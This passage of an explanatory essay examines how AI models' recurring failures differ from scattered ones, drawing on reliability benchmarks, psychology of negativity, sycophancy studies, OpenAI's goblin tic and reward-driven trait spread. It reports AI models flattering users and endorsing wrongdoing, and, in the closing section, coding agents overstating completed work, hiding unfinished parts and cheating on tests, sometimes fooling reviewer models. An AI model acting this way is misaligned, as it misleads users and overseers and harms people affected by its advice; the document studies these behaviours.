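A habit also affects every copy of the model at once. Suppose a thousand companies each give their assistant the same refund request. With the scattered assistant, about 100 requests go wrong, nearly always between 80 and 120. With the fixed assistant, there is a 90% chance that none go wrong and a 10% chance that all thousand do. The expected number of failures is 100 either way, and each company faces the same 10% risk on its one request. But an insurer covering all thousand companies would much prefer the scattered assistant,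 and so would a regulator worried about many firms failing on the same day.

Whether a failure repeats depends partly on whether the user retries the same request or rewords it. Most models choose each token with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, a model will usually respond to an identical request in nearly the same way, so an error that appeared only sometimes may now appear every time. The model's behaviour is then more consistent but no more accurate. Rewording the request may avoid an error that persisted through plain retries, but a quirk in the full sense would persist through rewording too.

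### A known fault is easier to work around

Suppose a user has time to check ten tasks in every hundred. If the user knows which ten the fixed assistant gets wrong, checking those will catch every error. With the scattered assistant, ten checks catch one of the ten errors on average. To catch them all, the user would have to check all hundred tasks, which may take as long as doing the work by hand.

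Test results show this advantage when users can tell which kinds of task a model tends to fail. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of retail tasks but only 8.3% of car insurance tasks. A company that knew this breakdown, and not just the overall accuracy of 32%, could use the model for retail work and keep it away from insurance claims. Companies could also divide tasks between models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 66.5%, but GPT-5.4 was better at bookings and Kimi-K3 was slightly better at retail. Sending each kind of task to the model that did best on it would have raised accuracy to 70.5%, although that figure is slightly too high because the best models were chosen after seeing the results.

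This only works if the user can recognise a bad task before relying on the answer, and a fixed failure may not be recognisable. If the tasks that the fixed assistant fails have nothing obvious in common, a user who meets each task only once can't distinguish it from the scattered assistant. Rabanser and colleagues say that a model which fails on a "fixed, identifiable subset of tasks" permits targeted debugging and safe deployment with guardrails, and it matters as much that the subset is identifiable as that it is fixed.

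Knowing about a fault also doesn't repair it. Someone who learns that an assistant approves every business plan can stop trusting its approval and avoid a bad investment, but still has no second opinion. Each new user has to learn about the fault, and what they learn may become outdated when the developer updates the model.

Other people can also exploit a repeated failure once they know about it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check when a caller volunteers a booking reference. Skipping the check does no harm if the caller owns the account. But if the agent skips it every time, anyone who can guess a booking reference can reliably get into the account. Scattered lapses at the same overall rate would be harder to exploit.

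### How soon a user meets a habit

Most users can encounter a quirk even if it appears in few replies. If it appears in 2% of replies, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is 1 − 0.98^n. Half of users will have seen it within 35 replies, and 98% within 200. After 200 replies, users will have seen it four times on average, and 76% will have seen it at least three times, which is often enough to notice a pattern. Scattered errors at the same 2% rate would appear just as often but have less in common, so users would find it harder to see them as one fault.

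The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the quirk appears in every reply about one subject, that 2% of users ask only about that subject, and that nobody else ever raises it. The rate is still 2% of replies, but now 2% of users see the quirk in every reply and the other 98% never see it. Most real habits probably fall between these cases. A developer who knows only the overall rate can't tell whether nearly everyone sees the quirk occasionally or a few people see it constantly.

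### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough attempt to measure these differences. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had cleared of grading errors. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, injected faults such as timeouts, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

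They grouped their twelve metrics into four dimensions:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources.
- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under faults, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. One metric tests whether the confidence is right on average, another whether successes get more of it than failures, and a third combines the two.
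- Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks a rule of the task and how serious the breach is.

For outcome consistency, they average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The fixed assistant therefore scores 1.0. The scattered assistant, with a success rate of 0.9 on every task, scores 0.8², or 0.64, in the long run. With only five runs per task, it would average about 0.71, because some tasks would look perfect by luck. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results. The team corrected it after readers found the mistake, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, so the preprint's figures for this metric are out of date.

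The formula gives a high score to a model that fails consistently. On the tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest. A model's score on a hard task also drops from 1 to 0 when it goes from never solving the task to solving it half the time, which most users would call an improvement.

The study's main finding is that reliability rose far more slowly than accuracy. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable on GAIA.

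The τ-bench half of this finding depends on how one measures progress, though the GAIA half is harder to explain away. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, and reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Accuracy gained more in absolute terms, but the two improved almost equally when measured by how far they remained from a perfect score. The error rate fell by 48%, and the reliability score's distance from 1 fell by about 42%. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give some support for this second measure in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, where they say they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

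According to the same post, the pattern of failures would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, which for high-stakes work without supervision means 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.9%, a scattered assistant would get a task right eight times in a row 99.2% of the time, close to the fixed assistant's 99.9%. Over a thousand repeats, however, it would get every one right only 37% of the time.

The predictability dimension does not capture the main advantage of a known habit. Suppose the scattered and fixed assistants both report 90% confidence on every task. Both are right 90% of the time, so both score 0.91 on predictability, even though an experienced user could foresee every one of the fixed assistant's failures. The metric measures how well an agent can judge its own performance. Models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably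 better at predicting which tasks they will fail, and some recent ones are worse.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because violations are "a tail phenomenon", and averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They treat any deterioration in safety as a separate hard constraint, which is close to the idea of a dealbreaker because a good score elsewhere can't make up for it.

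However, their safety score is itself an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the mean severity of violations, where the worst kind has a severity of 1. The agent in their example would score 0.99. Keeping the score separate stops other qualities from diluting it, but 0.99 still looks excellent. A measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes, would come closer to what they want.

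The violation rates are more informative than the score. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule on 6.4% of the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compared with 5.1% for its predecessor in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With so few tasks, that difference is too small to show that the newer model is worse, but there is no sign that its much higher accuracy brought fewer violations. For Claude Opus 4.7, arachnemag reads a rate of 12% from the paper's chart. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o judged what counted as a violation, so these rates include its errors. Rabanser and colleagues did, however, find markedly fewer violations among recent leading models than among older ones.

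A high score on one of the three dimensions that remain in the overall score can still offset a low score on another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists GAIA scores of 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, which average to 0.79. A deployer who needs the same request to produce the same result every time should look at the consistency score of 0.61. Averaging also shrinks the difference between fixed and scattered failures. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score, which makes up a third of the overall score, so the gap between 1.0 and 0.64 changes the overall score by only 0.04.

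## Do people judge an assistant by its worst trait?

People usually give a bad quality more weight than a good one, but they seldom base their judgment on a single fault. Most of the evidence concerns how people judge events, institutions and romantic partners, so it applies to assistants only by analogy. In one series of experiments with language models, people preferred the assistant with the harmful fault.

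### Event for event, bad outweighs good

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a much-cited review by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), concludes that bad events affect people more than good events of the same kind and size. For example, people are more upset about losing $50 than happy about gaining $50. In a diary study that the review cites, people had lower well-being the day after a bad day, but a good day made no noticeable difference to the next one. The review also concludes that bad impressions form faster than good ones and are harder to correct. If this is true of software, users might still distrust an assistant after its developer fixes a fault.

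The team did not collect its evidence systematically, because the subject was too broad for a keyword search. It started from about 100 replies to an email it had sent to social psychologists, who may have found it easier to recall studies that fit the pattern. In the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, a team member says that they "searched hard" for cases where good is stronger, all else being equal, and found none.

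But all else is often not equal. One well-known study in the review found that lottery winners were no happier than other people about a year later, while people paralysed in accidents were less happy. As Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can show that winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad. Similarly, there is no obvious way to decide whether an assistant's made-up citation is as bad as a clear explanation is good.

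The review also says that many good events can outweigh one bad one, and simple arithmetic shows how many bad replies this allows. If a bad reply counts w times as much as a good one, and a share b of an assistant's replies are bad, the user's overall impression stays positive as long as b is below 1/(1 + w). If bad replies count double, the impression stays positive until a third of replies are bad. If 5% of replies are bad, each one has to count more than 19 times as much as a good one to make the impression negative.

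A mild bias against bad replies could decide which of two similar assistants people choose, though it would take an extreme one to make them give up on assistants altogether. Suppose the first assistant gives bad replies 5% of the time and the second only 1%, but the second's good replies are each worth 10% less. If a bad reply counts w times as much as one of the first assistant's good replies, the first scores 0.95 − 0.05w and the second about 0.89 − 0.01w. The second scores higher once w is above about 1.5.

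### Trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, applied a similar idea to institutions. The evidence came from a survey about a fictitious nuclear power plant. People read 45 hypothetical news events and said how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news had a much greater effect than good news. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

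According to Slovic's record of the survey, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, participants rated each event as though it were the only one. The survey therefore measured how people react to an isolated headline, but a regular user of an assistant may get a bad reply after several hundred good ones.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's reactions to news about an industry depended on their initial trust in that industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. So a fault that drives away a new user might not bother someone who has relied on the same assistant for a year.

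These surveys don't cover recurring faults, and the evidence on repetition that Baumeister and colleagues collected is mixed. One theory they discuss is that people react mainly to changes and come to take stable conditions for granted, so users might stop noticing a verbal tic. But a study of pregnant women found that losing resources, such as money or support, had a stronger effect on those who had suffered an earlier loss. I would guess that people get used to a harmless quirk but grow less patient with one that causes them trouble every time, though this research didn't test that.

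### Dealbreakers that people state and dealbreakers they act on

Psychologists have studied dealbreakers most closely in the choice of romantic partners. *Relationship dealbreakers* (Jonason, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) reports six studies with more than 6,500 people in total. In the largest, 5,541 single Americans picked an average of about six dealbreakers from a list of 17.

Another of the six studies measured how bad traits weigh against good ones. The researchers told 262 people only how many "dealmakers" (attractive traits) and dealbreakers a potential partner had, ranging from all dealmakers to all dealbreakers. Interest changed faster when dealbreakers outnumbered dealmakers than when dealmakers outnumbered dealbreakers. Near an even split, the slope of the fitted curve was 1.54 on the dealbreaker side and 1.24 on the dealmaker side. Further out, the slopes were 1.09 and 0.54.

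That is good evidence that people give bad traits extra weight, but it doesn't fit a veto, in which one dealbreaker is enough to rule a partner out. A veto would make interest drop most sharply between a partner with no dealbreakers and a partner with one. The fitted curve is almost flat there and falls fastest where dealbreakers slightly outnumber dealmakers. The labels were abstract, though, and people might react more strongly to a specific trait such as a violent temper.

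In *Disqualifiers or Preferences?*, Walter, Kliszewski and colleagues (2024) used data from real couples to test whether unacceptable traits act as a strict minimum or a heavy weight. They asked 522 couples which traits they would accept in a partner, built a simulated person from each participant's answers, and let the simulated people choose partners from the whole group. An unacceptable trait reduced a candidate's value to zero in one version and took 2 points off a score out of 10 in the other. They then counted how many simulated people ended up with the simulated version of their real partner.

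The version with the 2-point penalty recreated significantly more couples for nine of the eleven traits, including smoking, religion and politics. Only the partner's sex worked better as a strict requirement. These couples had been together for nearly 28 years on average, so some people may have come to object to a trait only after living with it. But a second sample of 259 couples who had been together for less than five years gave much the same result.

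Both samples include only people whom somebody chose, so probably few of them have the most severe faults. A survey of an assistant's current users has the same gap, because it misses everyone who has already left.

Dealbreakers can also add up. In *Dealbreakers, or dealbenders?* (Joel and Charlot, 2022), people read a story about a new relationship in stages and decided after each one whether to stay. Most stayed until they had encountered about four dealbreakers (Western University, 2022). Charlot suggested calling such traits "dealbenders" because they give people pause but may not end a relationship unless others turn up too. An assistant with several moderate faults might lose users in the same way, and a score based only on its worst trait would not show this risk.

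People also overestimate how readily they would reject someone. In *People Overestimate Their Willingness to Reject Potential Romantic Partners*, Joel, Teper and MacDonald (2014) offered single students a date with someone whose photo was unattractive. Only 16% of those asked to imagine the offer agreed to exchange contact details, compared with 37% of those who thought it was real. In a second experiment, the potential date had three traits that the student had earlier called dealbreakers, and students were again less willing to say no when they thought the person was real.

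This was partly because they didn't want to hurt the other person's feelings. Few users would have that worry about cancelling a subscription, so the gap between what people say and what they do may be smaller for software. Even so, records of who stopped using an assistant are much better evidence than a survey asking people whether they would leave over some fault.

What people will accept also depends on the alternative. Petrova (2025), in *Singlehood stigma and the fear of being alone*, describes research in which people became more willing to date someone with a dealbreaker trait when the alternative was staying single for years. By the same reasoning, users who tolerate a fault in the only assistant that can do a job may treat it as a dealbreaker once another assistant can do the job too.

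### When one failed requirement is enough

Strict elimination is more plausible when people choose from a long list. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory called elimination by aspects. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) describe it as a process that removes options in stages, with an element of chance, instead of finding the option with the highest overall value. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein give the example of someone looking for a flat, who first rules out every flat with a commute of more than thirty minutes, then every flat that costs more than $1,500 a month. The person continues until one flat is left, or few enough to compare properly.

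A company choosing a language model might first rule out every model that costs too much or stores data in the wrong country, then compare the rest on quality.

Such screening differs from judging by the worst trait because the result depends on the minimum the buyer sets. In the first section, a minimum of 5 ruled out assistant B, which scored 3 for honesty and 10 on the other four traits, and left A, which scored 8 on all five. If the minimum is 9 instead, both fail on honesty, but A also fails on the other four traits, so B wins despite having the lowest single score.

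People may also search for information in one way and decide in another. In *Value-directed information search in partner choice*, Wang, Ma and He (2022) note that many researchers expect people to choose partners using crude shortcuts, but recent experiments typically find that people let good traits compensate for bad ones. In their own experiments, they tracked what people looked at and found that people relied strongly on shortcuts when searching for information. If people choose software in a similar way, a new user could end a trial early after a bad first session, while an established user would treat the same fault as only one consideration.

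### What happens when people see a machine make a mistake

The best-known evidence on how people judge machines comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts and saw its errors. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

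*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported an apparently opposite result, with participants following advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker among people with forecasting experience and when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

The two results are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply after seeing errors. This would resemble Slovic's asymmetry, but people also seem to forgive another person's errors more easily than a machine's.

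We can't learn much about quirks from either experiment, because the forecasting errors were ordinary misses of varying size, with no recognisable habit behind them. To test quirks directly, researchers could give two groups assistants that make the same number of equally serious mistakes, one with unrelated mistakes and one with the same mistake each time, and record how long people keep using them. People might abandon the second assistant sooner because the pattern is easy to notice, or keep it longer because a predictable fault is easier to work around.

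User surveys are only a rough guide to this question. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, participants cited unreliability most often as a concern. This fits the idea that people give faults a lot of weight. But "unreliability" covers both scattered and recurring errors, and someone can worry about an assistant's errors and still use it every day.

### A harmful fault that people liked

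People often can't tell that sycophancy is bad, or don't mind it, whereas all the research on negativity assumes that they can tell when something is bad. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It chose only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. Because of this selection, that high figure is not an estimate of how often models are wrong about conflicts in general.

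Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four dilemmas, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of chat. The table gives the difference the sycophantic version made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

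| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest but still clear in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who got disapproving replies from the AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones.

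Even so, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the sycophantic model and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The experiment with labels also bears on algorithm aversion. Every participant read text written by an AI, but the team told half of them that a person wrote it. Those who believed this rated the reply higher for quality and trust. The label made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their view of the conflict. So people can think less of a machine's advice and still be influenced by it just as much, which is a reason not to assume that low ratings protect them from its influence.

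These results are limited evidence about preference because the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. People may dislike being told that they were wrong, and they might have liked a balanced reply as much as a flattering one. The team says that participants often took attempts at neutral replies as approval. Participants also only said that they wanted to return, after one session, and the dating experiments show that what people say they want can be far from what they do.

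It is also unclear whether the live chat caused harm. For the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them a smaller urge to apologise isn't clearly a bad outcome. The imagined dilemmas don't have this problem, because the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong.

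In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on short decisions, discussed in the first section, participants liked an assistant less when it became more sycophantic. But their ordinary assistant already favoured the user's side before the experimenters pushed it further, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that approved with one that disapproved. People may enjoy moderate agreement but dislike too much of it. They may also want support when the subject is their own conduct and information when it is a stock price. Together, the experiments suggest that users don't reliably reject sycophancy, but not that they always prefer it.

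### The worst trait by complaint and the worst by harm

If users don't reliably reject traits that harm them, the trait they complain about most may not be the one that does the most harm. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations. It refuses a harmless request in 2% of them, and half of the affected users complain. It endorses a bad decision in 10% of them, and 1% of the affected users complain. The refusals produce 1,000 complaints and the endorsements produce 100, but if each incident does the same harm, the endorsements do five times as much harm in total.

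The same split can occur within sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and finds that researchers use the word for many behaviours, from giving in on a factual question to softening criticism. In one experiment it cites, validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. In another, users disliked uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement to different degrees.

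A developer that relies on complaints might therefore remove the gushing tone and leave the one-sided facts. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that researchers can adjust a model's agreement and its praise separately, so reducing one need not reduce the other. They give GPT-5 as a possible example. OpenAI reported making changes to reduce its sycophancy, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that looks at advice on personal matters.

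Experts don't fully agree on what counts as sycophancy either. Of the 106 whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% considered it a significant problem in current AI systems. Most recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but they were divided over a model that defers to the user through its tone or avoids criticism. Ordinary users can hardly be expected to report those behaviours as faults when experts disagree about them.

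Ratings can be worse than uninformative, because developers train on them and use them to decide what to release. OpenAI's A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users, favoured the GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the harmful trait also brings people back.

Some of the harm also falls on people who never use the assistant. When someone decides not to apologise after a chat, the friend or partner they are in conflict with is harmed too, and satisfaction scores don't include that person. Complaints and cancellations can show a developer which faults drive users away, but the developer has to measure what happens after the conversation, including to other people, to find out which faults do the most damage.

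## Which lasting quirks have been documented, and how did they get into the models?

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is the best-explained quirk in a commercial language model, and one of the most harmless. OpenAI traced it to a single reward signal. Flattery and exaggerated reports of finished work can do far more damage, but nobody has traced either to its source as precisely.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

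In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few of each. It found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. If a word was rare to begin with, it is still rare after a 175% rise, and the company was not greatly alarmed. The habit had not lowered an evaluation score or caused a spike in a training metric.

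Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced two thirds of all goblin mentions. The personality's system prompt asked for a "playful and wise" mentor, which explains some of the whimsy. But mentions had been increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit.

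OpenAI compared replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. It compared only replies to the same task, so a difference in scores couldn't come from fantasy stories being easier to do well. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the replies containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

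That percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure how strong the preference was, but even a slight preference can have a large effect if training applies it many times. If 0.1% of replies mention a goblin at first, and each update raises the odds of a mention by 1%, about 2% of replies will mention one after 300 updates.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked replies with and without the prompt during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if mentions doubled from 8% to 16% of replies with the prompt, they might have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of replies without it. This is good evidence that the habit spread from replies with the prompt to those without it, since the same model writes both and a change to its parameters can affect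 both.

OpenAI also describes a loop through which later training can reinforce such a habit:

1. The reward signal gives playful replies higher scores.
2. Some of those replies contain goblins, so the model learns to write about goblins more often.
3. The developer collects replies that the model has written and uses them as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns to imitate the examples, including the goblins.
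5. The model's new replies contain more goblins, and some of these replies can become examples in turn.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant. The data therefore contained examples that could have fed the loop, but OpenAI didn't work out how much of the spread came from recycled examples and how much came directly from the reward.

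### Whether the fix was superficial

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This alone would have cut total goblin mentions by about two thirds if the personality's users then saw them only as often as everyone else did. The company also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The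 habit was still in the model, and OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the instruction for users who like the goblin mentions.

Critics online called the fix superficial and argued that the deeper problem was that OpenAI poorly understood its training process. The criticism is fair to the Codex instruction but less fair to the other changes, which addressed causes the company had found. It applies better to how the company found those causes, which depended on staff and users happening to notice an odd word that was easy to search for. A habit such as always taking the user's side has no keyword, so neither the November check nor the data filter would have caught it.

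OpenAI also didn't explain why the signal favoured creature metaphors. Perhaps the metaphors themselves counted as playful, or perhaps replies that were playful in other ways tended to contain them. If the second explanation is right, another reward for playfulness could produce another tic.

### How a reward changes traits it doesn't target

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation for how reinforcement learning changes a trait, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Each reply gets a trait score, s, which could be 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level, T, is the average score. For each reply, ω is its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

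change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive if the update tends to favor replies with more of the trait. The second term covers any change in the score of a given reply, Δs. This term is zero for traits visible in the text, such as mentioning a goblin, because the text of a given reply doesn't change. It matters only for traits that researchers measure inside the model, where the same reply can get a different score after an update. Biologists call this formula the Price equation and use it to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

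If a share p of replies has a trait and the rest lack it, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average ω between the two groups. For example, if 10% of replies flatter the user, an update might multiply the probability of each of those by 1.09 and of every other reply by 0.99. The difference in ω is then 0.10, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.009, and flattery rises from 10% to 10.9% of replies.

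The equation doesn't depend on whether flattering replies became more likely because they were flattering or because they also happened to be clear and correct. Soubki and colleagues call the second case trait hitchhiking, and suggest it as a mechanism for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely. A trait that never appears in a reply can't spread this way.

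They tested the equation on sycophancy in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied across training runs, from 10% to 90%. Every five updates, they measured how far a wrong suggestion pulled the model towards that answer. The equation's running estimate closely matched the measured change.

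The equation is true by definition and ω is known only after an update, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. The equation can help audit training but can't forecast a quirk before training starts. The experiment's design is more interesting because it suggests how a reward for correctness alone can favour deference. When suggestions are usually right, following them usually gives the correct answer. Real users are often right too, so a developer could make a model more sycophantic without rewarding agreement or asking anyone whether they liked the answer.

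### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations with Claude. The team randomly sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these (6%), users asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. A second model then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, keep its position when challenged, praise ideas only as much as they deserved, and speak frankly.

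Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Outside relationships, the overall rate was about 7%.

An average over all of Claude's traffic would have hidden the problem almost completely. Sycophantic guidance conversations made up only about 0.5% of the sample, and those about relationships about 0.2%. Yet when people asked Claude about a relationship, one in four conversations was sycophantic. In some of the sycophantic ones, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

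The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret. If someone says a dream was a message from a dead parent, graders could reasonably disagree about whether a sympathetic reply is sycophantic. The grader was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, so it may share some of the habits it was used to detect. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

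Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in others (15%). Anthropic suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially when the user gives only one side of a story.

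More frequent pushback can explain very little of the difference between domains. If the 18% and 9% rates applied everywhere, the sycophancy rate would be 10.9% in relationship conversations and 10.4% in the others, a gap of half a percentage point. The real gap is about 18 points. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else causes most of the gap. One-sided stories seem a more likely cause, because nearly every account of a quarrel with a partner is one-sided.

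Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship conversations that imitated the ways users had pushed back. It then gave the models the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and graded how the models continued them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved in other domains. These were deliberately hard cases, so the improvement may not be as large in ordinary chats. Much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

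### Agents that overstate their work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research writes that models working alone on long tasks often stopped before finishing and then reported that the task was done. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Their reports listed everything they had completed, sometimes with checkmarks, and left out or played down the missing parts, which tended to be the difficult ones.

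For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them, so the existing tests passed only because the old code was still running. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a script for setting up new computers printed errors, and the model said the job was done without mentioning them.

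When Greenblatt asked directly whether a task was complete, the models typically admitted at once that it wasn't. A user who knows that they tend to give a false impression that work is finished can therefore get a more accurate answer by asking.

A second model is a less dependable check. Reviewer models that Greenblatt told to be critical did reasonably well on simple cases, but misleading reports convinced some of them, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Work that involved cheating could look better to a reviewer than honest work that had achieved more. Demirer and colleagues' case for long AI chains depends on a final check, which such reports can defeat.

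Overstated reports can also make a more capable agent less useful. Suppose one agent finishes 70 out of 100 tasks but reports that it finished all 100. Another finishes 60 and accurately lists the 40 it didn't finish. The second agent's user can go straight to those 40, while the first agent's user has to check all 100 to find the 30 unfinished ones.

It is unclear how common the habit is. Greenblatt gives no overall rate, and says these tasks were longer, more difficult and harder to check than most people's. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. The post also cites Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary coding session ends in a misleading report. Greenblatt expects the problem to be rarer when a programmer works closely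 with the model on standard software.

Greenblatt guesses that this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. If a grader can't easily tell whether a difficult part of a task is missing, a model may get a better score by skipping it quietly than by attempting it and visibly failing. The models may also have learned to stop early because some training setups penalised long answers or cut them off. Outsiders can't check either idea without access to the training data and the graders.

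Lack of ability could produce some of the same behaviour. A commenter on Redwood Research's post, who had seen similar problems with both models, asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The quick admissions suggest that inability isn't the whole explanation, at least for unfinished tasks. But they are weaker evidence than a person's confession would be, because a direct question may prompt the model to check something for the first time.

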